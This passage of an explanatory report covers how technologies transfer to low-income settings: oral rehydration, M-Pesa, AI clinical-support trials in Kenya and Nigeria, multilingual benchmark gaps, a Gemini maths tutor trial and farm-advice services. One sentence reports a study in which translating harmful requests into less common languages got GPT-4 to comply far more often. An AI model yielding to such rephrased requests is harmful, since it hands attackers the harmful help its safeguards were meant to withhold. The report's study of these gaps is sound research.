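| The same survey | Episodes that people treated in any way | 35%, with the home-made drink |
| Chowdhury's 1984 survey | Varies with the definition of use | 2% to 55%, with the home-made drink |
| Later figures from Cash | All episodes | About half, with the home-made drink, packets or other fluids |
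| The same | More severe episodes only | 82%, with any of these |

Chowdhury, who worked for BRAC, spent time in a village to find out why people weren't using the drink. One complaint was that it didn't stop the diarrhoea, which was true, because it is meant to prevent dehydration. Villagers also recognised four illnesses that doctors would all have called diarrhoea, so a mother who had learned to use the drink for "diarrhoea" might not think to use it for the other three. Cash's list of seven points begins with the local names for these illnesses.

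BRAC had been teaching mothers, but men often decided how to treat a sick child. So its staff began speaking to men at village markets. They also taught in schools and stayed longer in each area. Some families couldn't afford even *gur*, so BRAC also tried a version made with rice. It worked well medically, but many mothers preferred sugar because the rice had to be cooked, which used fuel. Even after people learned about the treatment, getting them to use it took a long time. In late 1997, a new national campaign was still trying to raise use from 60% to 80%, according to The Communication Initiative's *Control of Diarrhoeal Diseases (CDD) Programme*.

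Packets have since largely replaced the home-made drink. Billah and colleagues (*Bangladesh*, 2019) attribute this to worries that home mixing was unsafe and unreliable. A non-profit company now sells packets nationwide and covers the costs of the business from sales (Child Health Task Force, 2019). Bangladeshi packets are now made for half a litre of water, the amount BRAC had taught, rather than the standard litre. It is therefore hard to say how much of today's high use is due to BRAC's lessons and how much to cheap packets in the shops. The effect on deaths is even harder to measure, because child mortality was falling for many reasons. Cash has no doubt that the treatment helped, but he considers the figures on knowledge and use more reliable.

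### The loan service that people used to send money

M-Pesa began as a way to repay small loans. In 2003 the British government awarded £1 million to the phone company Vodafone to develop it, according to UKCDR's *Supporting Technological Innovation to Improve Financial Inclusion*. A pilot started in Kenya in October 2005 with Safaricom, Vodafone's local partner, and Faulu, a lender to small businesses. Safaricom gave phones to selected groups of Faulu's customers, and staff taught them to pay by text message.

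Customers in the M-Pesa pilot soon found uses for it besides repaying loans. Rapid Transition Alliance's *From financial exclusion to financial revolution* describes businesses paying one another and leaving their takings in the system overnight, and people sending phone credit as a kind of money to relatives outside the pilot area. Loan repayments were more awkward, because the lender would have had to redesign its procedures. Safaricom launched M-Pesa in March 2007 as a general service for sending money, with the slogan "Send money home", and 1.2 million people joined in its first year.

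M-Pesa's pilot was small enough for staff to meet the customers and watch what they did. MicroSave, a consultancy that helped to run it, concluded in a briefing note that staff could observe what customers valued but could not assume it. M-Pesa also recorded every payment and whether the money had arrived. Staff found that the shopkeepers who acted as agents ran short of cash or electronic money, so they began to monitor agents' balances and required shops to apply in groups whose members could top one another up.

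Customers could decide what a payment was for, but they could not change the accounting rules. An agent could pay out cash only if the customer's account held enough money, and the sender and the recipient each got a text message confirming the transfer. If agents had been free to improvise with these rules, as villagers did with the pump's bolts, nobody would have trusted the balance on the phone.

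### How much did M-Pesa help households?

The economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri surveyed Kenyan households repeatedly from 2008. In a 2014 paper, they found that after a setback such as illness or a lost job, households without M-Pesa cut their consumption by about 7%, while those with it did not measurably cut theirs. M-Pesa users received more money, and from a wider range of people.

In a 2016 paper in *Science*, Suri and Jack compared places where the number of M-Pesa agents had grown quickly with places where it had grown slowly. They estimated that the service had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2% of the total, out of poverty and had helped about 185,000 women move from farming into business.

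In a 2019 critique, Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere argued that the estimates did not properly account for existing traders who lost customers to the new businesses, people who fell into debt through mobile lending, or profits that went to foreign shareholders. Another difficulty is that agents might have opened shops where incomes were about to rise anyway. Suri and Jack checked for this and found little sign of it, but their first survey came more than a year after M-Pesa launched, so they had no earlier data on the same households.

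These objections matter more for the poverty figure than for the result on setbacks. A woman who opens a stall may take trade from her neighbour, but she takes none by accepting money from her brother when she is ill. A randomised trial in Bangladesh also supports the basic mechanism. Jean Lee, Jonathan Morduch and colleagues (2021) taught poor rural families, and relatives who had moved to the city, to use a similar service. After a year, active users were sending home substantially more money, and consumption in the villages had risen by 7.5%. The city relatives reported worse health, possibly because they were working harder to send the money. There is good reason to think M-Pesa helped many families through bad times, but the poverty figure of 194,000 households is much less certain.

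### Which parts can users safely change?

Redfield mentions a German ambulance that became a minibus in Ghana. It gave people transport they needed, but it became more dangerous as its owners packed in more passengers and it wore out. A technology that tolerates changes can also tolerate harmful ones, so designers need a way to separate the parts that may vary from those that must stay fixed.

The makers of the pump and the drink got this wrong at first. Morgan thought the bolts were essential, but they weren't. BRAC thought women could safely remember "one pinch and two scoops", but some couldn't. Both found out by watching people use the technology or testing what people had made with it.

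When users are unlikely to notice a harmful mistake, designers have more reason to fix that part of the design in advance, make errors difficult and test samples afterwards. If a steel bar slips out of a pump's lever, the person pumping knows at once and can try something else. But contaminated water can look clean, and a drink with twice the proper salt looks much like a safe one. Users can't correct these mistakes because they can't detect them, and the person harmed may be a small child. Similarly, a clinic might safely reword an AI system's answers but not alter its dose limits.

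Holding a part fixed also excludes people who can't meet the requirement. The WHO's litre packet gave an accurate dose, but only to families who had a packet, a litre container and someone who could read. The *Lancet* wrote in a 1981 comment, quoted by Chowdhury, that a more exact mixture makes patients more dependent on the health service, while a rougher one reaches more people. The non-standard plugs on the French lighting kit similarly kept out local electricians as well as amateurs.

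BRAC's staff worked out that any container would do if the concentration was right, so they controlled the water level and let the mother choose the pot. The installers of the "B" type pump similarly insisted on a minimum distance from latrines but otherwise let the village choose the site. In both cases, somebody had to know exactly why a rule existed before they could relax the parts that weren't needed.

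### Is this only hindsight?

People wrote about these three technologies because they succeeded, and a reason for success is easy to find once the result is known. Some of the supposed reasons also appear in failures. The Orissa stove programme, for example, involved villagers at least as closely as the Bush Pump's makers did.

Whether a transfer counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. In the early 1980s, when families were using the drink in only 17% of cases, BRAC's programme could have been cited as training that didn't change behaviour. The Bush Pump looked like a great success in 1998, but ten years later the water system that used it as the standard pump was collapsing.

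M-Pesa is closer to a test, because companies tried similar services elsewhere. *Designing Mobile Money Services* (Mas and Morawczynski, 2009) reports that the Tanzanian version, launched in April 2008, had only just passed 100,000 customers about a year later, less than a tenth of the Kenyan figure. South Africa's WIZZIT had attracted 250,000 in over four years. The Kenyan pilot had already shown what customers might want before the Tanzanian launch, so learning from users can't be the whole explanation. Omwansa, in an article on what followed M-Pesa's launch, attributes much of its success to the state of Kenya's phone and banking industries. Safaricom dominated the Kenyan phone market, so most of the people a customer wanted to pay were already on its network. Mobile money eventually became common in Tanzania too, so the difference was partly one of speed.

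BRAC's case is the least vulnerable to hindsight because its staff recorded results as they went, including disappointing ones. Anyone can check that women were swapping the measures before BRAC changed the recipe, and that use was low before it started talking to men. The accounts of the Bush Pump and M-Pesa rely more on what their makers remembered or chose to tell. Even BRAC's records can't show how many other programmes listened to their users, changed course and failed anyway. To find out, researchers would have to pick a group of pilot projects before anyone knew the results, record which ones changed their design in response to users, and follow all of them for several years.

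## How well do AI systems serve users their developers never observed?

Unlike Morgan and BRAC's staff, the developers of a general-purpose AI system seldom see the places where people use it. Other researchers have asked the users, compared models across languages, and run trials in clinics and schools. Their findings vary a good deal, partly because they depend on who is judging.

### What users in Kenya and Nigeria report

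The term "alignment debt" comes from *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025), a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Respondents could tick as many complaints about AI tools as they liked from a list, and the paper sorted the complaints into four kinds. Most respondents used ChatGPT, and about half used Meta AI or Google's Gemini.

| Kind of alignment debt | Complaints that count towards it | Share of users |
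|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | It misunderstands my accent or language, lacks cultural awareness, is biased, or feels judgmental or rude | 52% |
| Infrastructural | It needs a stronger internet signal, or takes too long to load answers | 43% |
| Epistemic | It gives wrong answers, shares misinformation, or doesn't show its sources or reasoning | 34% |
| Interaction | I struggle with prompting or with being understood | 14% |

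The two most common single complaints, at 29% each, were about the signal and about accent or language. Only 9% complained of wrong answers. These percentages are of 385 people, after the researchers excluded 26 who had ticked only a privacy complaint or "other". They report that all 385 had at least one kind of debt, but the exclusion guarantees this.

About 85% of users said they checked AI answers against another source, usually Google. People with epistemic complaints were more likely to say they did than the rest (92% against 81%). People with connection problems were slightly less likely to. That difference could be chance, but it makes sense because looking something up also takes a connection.

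The sample is far from typical of either country. The researchers recruited through social media advertisements and professional networks, and 95% of respondents were under 35, 85% had studied beyond secondary school, and 79% used AI every day. The questionnaire was available in English and French, but not in Swahili or Hausa. Of 2,327 responses from four countries, the researchers kept 411 after removing duplicates, suspected fraud, and all responses from two countries that had too few. Oyemike and colleagues think less advantaged users would report heavier burdens, which is plausible, although people who use AI every day also have more chances to run into its faults.

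The survey also has no comparison group, such as students in Ohio, who might well tick "doesn't list its sources" too. So it shows that these young, educated users often find AI tools awkward, but not how much of that comes from living far from the developers.

### Has the language gap closed?

Language is easier to study, because researchers can ask a model the same question in two languages and compare the answers. Several tests did this. *DeepSEA* (2026) covers maths, science, translation and other tasks in the languages of Southeast Asia. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) gives AI agents tasks in English and ten other languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) has a model translate text through a series of languages and back, then scores how much of the meaning survives. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares English with African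 languages, using Qwen models, which anyone can download.

| Test | Model | English or well-resourced languages | Other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSEA*, maths | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 2.8 |
| *DeepSEA*, science | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 86.5 | 86.1 | 0.4 |
| *OmnilingualGAIA2*, best of three attempts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| The same | GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
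| Round-trip translation | Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0 | 79.4 | 13.6 |
| The same | GPT-OSS-120B (downloadable) | 79.0 | 27.8 | 51.2 |
| *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters (downloadable) | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| The same | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters (downloadable) | 82 | 39 | 43 |

The tests use different languages and scoring, so scores can only be compared within a test. In maths and science, the best commercial models do almost as well in other languages as in English, at least in those of Southeast Asia. Their performance drops more on longer tasks and on translation. *LoWAgent* (2026), which tests agents that operate websites, also shows that commercial models, including GPT-6 Luna, lose some of their ability outside English, and that downloadable models lose much more.

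The weakness of downloadable models matters to any charity that runs its own copy to avoid forced updates. A better model can also leave some users further behind. The larger version of Qwen2.5 improved by 27 points in English but only 9 in the African languages, so the gap widened. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and newer downloadable models may do better. Part of the problem is that models struggle to read the questions. For the smaller models in this test, translating the questions in African languages into English raised accuracy by nine points.

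An average score can also hide how unreliable a model is. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Claude Opus 4.7 trailed its English performance by 9 points when one success in three attempts was enough. On a single attempt it trailed by 14, and when all three attempts had to succeed, by 17.5. Most people ask once and have no easy way to tell whether they got a good attempt. (Some of the gap may come from faults in the translated tasks.)

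Models are better at understanding a language than at writing it. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Google's older Gemini 2.0 could sort texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but models had much more difficulty translating into African languages. A test made up of sorting tasks would therefore overstate how well a model could explain a treatment to a patient in one of these languages.

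Users of some languages also pay more. Developers charge by the token, and *The African Language Tax* (2026) counts how many tokens the same text needs in different languages. With the tokenizer OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, Swahili takes about 1.5 times as many tokens as English, Zulu 2.3 times, and Amharic 7.4 times. Newer designs have helped. Amharic needed 9.7 times as many tokens as English in Meta's Llama 3.1, but 3.1 times in Llama 4.

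When asked which languages it supports, a model can give the wrong answer. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5.4 left Balinese off its list and Claude Opus 4.6 left off Akan, yet each translated a sentence from the language it had omitted. A user who believed these lists would have given up unnecessarily.

The evidence on cultural knowledge and safety is older. In 2024 Junho Myung and colleagues tested models on questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, and GPT-4's scores differed by up to 57 percentage points between cultures. For cultures whose languages are scarce online, models did better when asked in English, which suggests that a model's knowledge of a culture is partly separate from its skill in the language. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach found that GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests in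 English, but with 79% if an attacker could try each request in several less common languages. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures show where gaps have appeared but not how large they are today.

### A safety net in Nairobi

Field trials can test how a system works with real patients. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. Its AI Consult tool sends the medical record to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a part of it, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, and then shows a green, yellow or red light. The clinician can ignore a yellow warning but has to read a red one, and can reject the advice either way. Penda's staff wrote the model's instructions, which include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of mistakes that deserve a red light. OpenAI's developers may never have seen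 such a clinic when they trained GPT-4o, but these instructions gave it a lot of information from people who knew the clinics.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is roughly one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. When staff rang patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

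The reviewers were judging records, and the tool also changed how clinicians wrote them. If a clinician forgot to enter a temperature, the tool showed a red light. A fuller record looks like better care, even when the clinician would have treated the patient the same way. The largest improvement was a 32% drop in history-taking errors, where it is hardest to tell from a record whether the clinician didn't ask a question or didn't write down the answer.

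A randomised trial followed, again with GPT-4o. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients over about three months in 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days. A panel of Kenyan family doctors, who didn't know which group each patient was in, then decided whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms or needed a hospital.

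The panel also read 2,000 records and again preferred those written with the tool. The odds that it approved of the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and of the treatment plan 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, which was not a significant difference. Clinicians with the tool were no better at deciding who needed antibiotics for a fever, or at finding malnutrition in children. They did spend about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, which more than covered the 4 cents the model cost.

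Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many patients at such clinics have illnesses that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning would change few outcomes. The trial was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, but not a much smaller one. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly and already provided fairly good care, so the tool might help more at a clinic with worse care.

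### Why the raw rates and the odds ratio disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, yet Agweyu and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. From the raw counts, the odds ratio is

(102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08,

or 8% higher odds with the tool. After adjustment, the odds are 23% lower.

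The likely reason is that the two groups were spread differently across clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and some clinicians work at busier clinics than others. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the other group's. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison makes whichever group has more patients there look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse the result.

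| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients were at the clinic with many failures. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The adjusted figure largely avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic and accounting for differences in failure rates between clinicians. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each estimate was very uncertain.

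The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it doesn't show that the tool worked. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. Per 1,000 patients, the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more.

### Two groups of doctors in Kano

The Penda studies leave open whether better records meant better decisions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Kano, Nigeria, that comes closer to an answer. At two private clinics, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients in the first half of 2025. The health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, received comments on it from an AI model, and then wrote a revised plan. A doctor at the clinic separately examined the same patient, wrote a plan and provided the treatment, so neither of the health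 worker's plans took effect. Afterwards, the doctor rated those two plans without being told which one the AI had influenced.

The model's instructions listed the tests the clinic could run, ruled out scans, and included a warning that patients seldom return for a second visit. Abaluck and colleagues don't name the model that gave the advice, though they later used GPT-5 to analyse it.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. In 95% of cases, they said the AI's advice had helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had examined the patients found an error in about 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but health workers ordered more tests that the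 doctors considered useless.

Academic doctors also reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, using only the written notes. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the advice cut that share by 16 percentage points. The clinic's doctors, who had been in the room with these patients, found errors in 93% of the original plans and a drop of 4 points after the advice, which could again be chance. The academics clearly preferred the revised plans, while the clinic's doctors, if anything, preferred the originals.

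This comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose these 59 patients because the clinic's doctors had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. With so few patients, the gap between the two groups of doctors is also uncertain. The two groups didn't differ much on long-term harm, where the academics saw a drop of 8 points and the clinic's doctors saw a drop of about 6.5.

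Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The model had instructions to treat this as a low priority unless the patient showed signs of severe heart trouble, but its advice could still put blood pressure first, as it did for a patient who had come about a painful leg. The academics gave more credit for this extra care than the clinic's doctors did. The academics may have been right, since they had more training and untreated high blood pressure kills people years later. But the clinic's doctors may have known, from talking to these patients, that they were unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

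### What the laboratory found

The researchers used blood and urine tests as a check that didn't depend on any doctor's opinion. They offered these for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered the tests. They could then see how many of the patients with these conditions would have been tested under each plan.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
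|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive test | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, tested under the health worker's first plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Tested under the plan revised after AI advice | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tested under the doctor's plan | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| All tests ordered: first plan, revised plan, doctor's plan | 364, 334, 147 | 31, 46, 15 | 48, 75, 22 |

After reading the model's advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests. This was mostly sensible, because it was the dry season and few people had malaria, but one of the 30 tests would have been positive. In that case, the model's advice was to confirm a positive test before giving the drug. The health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

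They also added 27 anaemia tests and found one more case. Since 11% of the patients in the screening had anaemia, 27 extra tests chosen at random would have found two or three. The numbers are small, but they give no evidence that the model could identify anaemic patients. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for one of these conditions, or gone without the right treatment, hardly changed.

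### Could the health workers tell good advice from bad?

A common safeguard is to let a person decide whether to accept the AI's advice. Health workers in Kano had this choice, and the records show that the model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. Of these changes, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither.

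Health workers accepted about 37% of the suggestions that would have brought them closer to the doctor's plan and 34% of those that would have moved them further from it. They chose best among suggestions about general care and worst among those about laboratory tests, where most of the advice they accepted led away from that plan. This measure assumes that the doctor was right, and the anaemia results show that the doctors missed a lot too. Still, the health workers' approval was a poor guide to whether the advice was good, which matters for any developer that trains models on users' approval.

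In the randomised trial in Nairobi, the panel examined 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 28%. This suggests that Penda's clinicians were turning down good advice, although the panel was working from records. The academics in Kano also worked from records, and they too viewed the AI's influence more favourably than the doctors on the spot did.

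### Evaluation from a distance

People who judge a system from its records can only see what somebody wrote down. The health workers in Kano missed symptoms or left them out, and neither the model nor the academics could fully correct for that. To test how much this mattered, the researchers asked the model for advice again, using the doctor's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. The model then made about 15% more suggestions on drugs and tests that agreed with the doctor, and about 10% fewer that didn't. The improvement was modest, so missing information explains only part of the problem.

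Developers increasingly use AI models as graders, which don't observe the users either. In the 2025 Penda study, GPT-4.1's grading of the records showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' grading. But AI graders don't always overstate the benefit. GPT-5's assessment of the plans for 450 patients in Kano showed no significant reduction in harm, similar to what the clinic's doctors found.

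Records are most likely to mislead when the system being tested also improves them. The academics in Kano and the reviewers in Nairobi both saw gains in the records that were hard to find in the patients. Measuring outcomes directly avoids this problem but can be expensive. The University of Birmingham estimates that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths. The Kano design is a useful compromise. With a few hundred patients, a second examination and some cheap tests, it revealed a problem that satisfaction surveys had missed.

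Some of the ways AI systems fail users never appear in a record of the conversation. Rawat, He and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Billion AI Index*, argue that tests of a model's abilities are little help in judging whether people can afford it, keep it running on a weak connection, or trust it. They propose rating AI systems on ten dimensions that include these, and discussed the idea in interviews with eleven people who build AI products for markets with these constraints. They accept that even if a system is rated well, showing that it is useful in a particular place would still require an evaluation there with the people it affects.

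### A maths tutor in Sierra Leone

The best result so far comes from a school trial that measured pupils' performance directly. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 schools in Port Loko District. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini's tutoring mode in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for most of the trial and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks.

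Pupils shared a device in pairs. The teacher introduced the topic, wrote the opening prompt, helped pairs who got stuck, and led a discussion at the end. Teachers had a day of training, in which they learned to tell the model the pupils' grade and that the pupils were in Sierra Leone. Teachers of the other classes had the same training, so the training can't explain the result.

The classes with the tutor scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test that an outside company set and marked, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The developer helped test its own product, although the researchers had published their analysis plan in advance. Each school also had a monitor to charge the devices and fix faults, and an ordinary school would not have one.

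Stronger pupils gained much more. The benefit grew by about 0.2 for each standard deviation that a pupil's starting score was above average. If the relationship is roughly linear, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a pupil one below gained about 0.06, almost nothing. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held the weaker pupils back. They write that helping pupils who start behind "will not come for free from improving AI capabilities".

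The tutor may have worked better than the clinic tools because maths depends less on local facts. A model that can explain fractions in California can probably explain them in Port Loko, and *DeepSEA* shows that the best models' performance outside English drops least in maths. But a model can't diagnose anaemia in a patient in Kano unless somebody examines her. In terms of Moscona and Sastry's seed model, general quality probably has a higher weight in a maths lesson than in a consultation. The teachers may matter just as much, because they chose the topics and noticed who was stuck, whereas the Peruvian laptops had changed little about how anyone taught. No group of pupils used the tutor without a teacher, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the tutor and how much from the teachers.

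### Would a better model solve the problem?

One objection to the clinic results is that the models are out of date. Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in 2024, and the Kano advice dates from early 2025. Models have improved a lot since then. Agweyu and colleagues say that their results describe one moment and that newer versions are likely to reason better.

The objection is mostly right about language for people who can use the best commercial models, and it may also be right about much of the bad advice in Kano. Health workers who accept a third of all suggestions without sorting good from bad would do far more good if nine in ten suggestions were sound, instead of about half. A stronger model might also follow its local instructions more faithfully, including those on blood pressure.

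Other parts of the problem depend less on the model. A better model still can't use a symptom that the health worker didn't ask about or write down, unless it prompts her to go back and ask. It also can't make a clinician act on a warning, and in Nairobi the panel approved of most of the advice that clinicians didn't follow. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because clinicians find it awkward to act on advice that arrives after they have explained the treatment. A slower but more capable model might have achieved less, though speed is probably less of a constraint now. And where 98% of patients recover without trouble, even perfect advice can do little to improve the overall result.

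None of these trials compared an older model with a newer one in the same setting. The Sierra Leone trial switched models partway through, but the researchers didn't test pupils at that point. Researchers could easily make the comparison with the Kano records, which hold the health workers' original notes, the doctors' plans and the laboratory results for the same patients. They could give the notes to a current model, with the same instructions, and count how much of its advice agrees with the doctors and how many of the 49 anaemic patients it recommends testing. If it picked out most of them, the old model was the problem. If it did no better than chance, the notes probably lacked the necessary information, and the next improvement would have to come from changing what health workers ask and record.

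## Who should adapt a general-purpose AI system to a place, and how?

In Nairobi, Penda's staff adapted a rented model themselves. OpenAI could have adapted it centrally instead. A community could also train its own model or adopt an "open-weight" one, whose parameters (weights) the developer has released for anyone to download.

| | The developer adapts centrally | A deployer adapts a rented model | A community trains or owns a model |
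|---|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Everything, for all users at once | Instructions, documents and tools; weights only if the developer sells that service | Everything in its own copy |
| Main costs | Data and tests for each place, spread over many users | Local experts' time and a charge per answer | Data, engineers and computers, however few people use the model |
| Who has the knowledge | Engineers who know the model but seldom the place | Staff who know the place but can't inspect the model | Speakers who know the language but may lack engineers |
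| Who can answer for harm | A company, often abroad | A local organisation, which may blame the model | Whoever runs the copy, if anyone has formal responsibility |

### One farmer's question, two ways to adapt

In-context adaptation changes what a model receives along with the question, such as instructions, examples, documents and the output of other programs, but not the model's parameters. In-weight adaptation changes the parameters by training the model further.

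*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) traces an imagined question through an in-context service. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, rings an advice line and asks in Swahili when to plant. One program turns her speech into text and another translates it into English. The service identifies the question as one about beans that depends on the weather, so it requests a forecast. It also searches a collection of farming documents for passages on planting beans in Kenya, a step called retrieval. A language model uses the question, the forecast and the passages to write an answer. Other programs translate the answer into Swahili and read it aloud, and the farmer hears it five to eight seconds after asking.

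If a research institute releases a new bean, staff can add a page to the collection and the next caller may hear about it. But maintaining the collection takes a lot of work. Collis and colleagues describe five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, most of which used dozens of sources or more. Staff had to find the documents, negotiate for some of them and keep checking that the advice was correct. Each extra program can also introduce errors. In Hindi, a speech program misheard "mushroom", the translation program turned the result into "mosquitoes", and the service searched for the wrong thing.

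Digital Green, the non-profit that runs the farm-advice service FarmerChat, has tried the in-weight method for Bihar. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how its staff had agricultural experts correct draft answers to farmers' real questions. The staff then split 11,966 corrected answers into 110,723 single facts, such as how much urea to put on a hectare of rice 21 days after transplanting. They trained one model to list the facts relevant to a question and used a second to turn the list into a friendly reply.

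Nutrient ratios carry over from Bihar to Kenya, but the Embu farmer would need different facts about pests, approved pesticides and planting calendars, so Kenyan experts would have to check thousands of answers. The team would also have to test the model in Swahili, because the Bihar experiments used English questions. A model can't learn next week's weather in Embu from training, so even this service would have to fetch a forecast.

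If she spoke only Gikuyu, another Kenyan language, the service would need further training to recognize her speech. Digital Green and its partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and used the 76 hours they had validated to tune a speech-to-text program. The tuned program was the best for Gikuyu at the time. But the results got much worse when its text was passed to a translation program, possibly because different programs write the marks above Gikuyu vowels differently.

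### What the extra training achieved

Singh and colleagues measured recall, the share of the experts' facts that a model included, and precision, the share of the model's facts that matched the experts'. The usual combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, untuned | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| Tuned on 12,000 expert-checked examples | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
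| Tuned on 62,000 mixed examples, many machine-written | 23.6% | 54.9% | 33.0% |
| Tuned on 130,000 mixed examples | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untuned | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3 8B (open-weight), untuned | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned on 12,000 examples | 15.1% | 84.3% | 25.6% |

An expert answer contained about nine facts. GPT-4o Mini included between two and three of them before tuning and between four and five afterwards. However, nearly half of the facts the tuned model listed were not in the experts' answers. Singh and colleagues accept this because they think leaving out a dose is more dangerous than adding an imprecise fact. That seems right if the additions are harmless. On 200 pesticide questions, the tuned model outright contradicted the experts about three times and untuned models about six times, but these numbers are too small to show whether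 the additions are harmless.

A small deployer could easily waste money on tuning. Tuning on 62,000 mixed examples made the model worse, and the open-weight Llama model barely improved. Switching to Gemini 1.5 Pro would have brought most of the benefit. These are old models, and newer ones may need the tuning less. The paper reports an 85% saving compared with GPT-4, but that figure leaves out the experts' time, and the untuned GPT-4o Mini is just as cheap.

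The researchers did not compare tuning with retrieval, so their work does not show which would have served Bihar's farmers better. They say that pesticide approvals and resistance can change within one to three years. Staff can replace an outdated document in minutes, but updating a tuned model would require retraining it. A service can also use both methods. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Indian chatbot that combines a tuned model with a searchable collection.

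### Eight services and the people behind them

In *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied eight services in seven countries and 18 languages. They interviewed ten AI developers and seven "domain experts", who worked with field staff and users, and identified six factors that shaped the services.

| Factor | Example of what a team did |
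|---|---|
| Language | FarmerChat's team listed Bhojpuri words so that the system could convert them to Hindi |
| Institution | Shiksha Copilot, a lesson planner, used official state formats, because teachers submit the plans to supervisors |
| Safety | PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers in Africa, sent urgent and medical questions to human staff |
| Task | ReadAI, which assesses children's reading, kept their mistakes, which ordinary speech recognition tends to correct |
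| End-user demography | CataractBot, for eye-surgery patients, took voice notes because many elderly patients saw poorly |
| Domain | VetBot's experts caught it recommending goat treatments for lambs, which have a similar name in Tamil |

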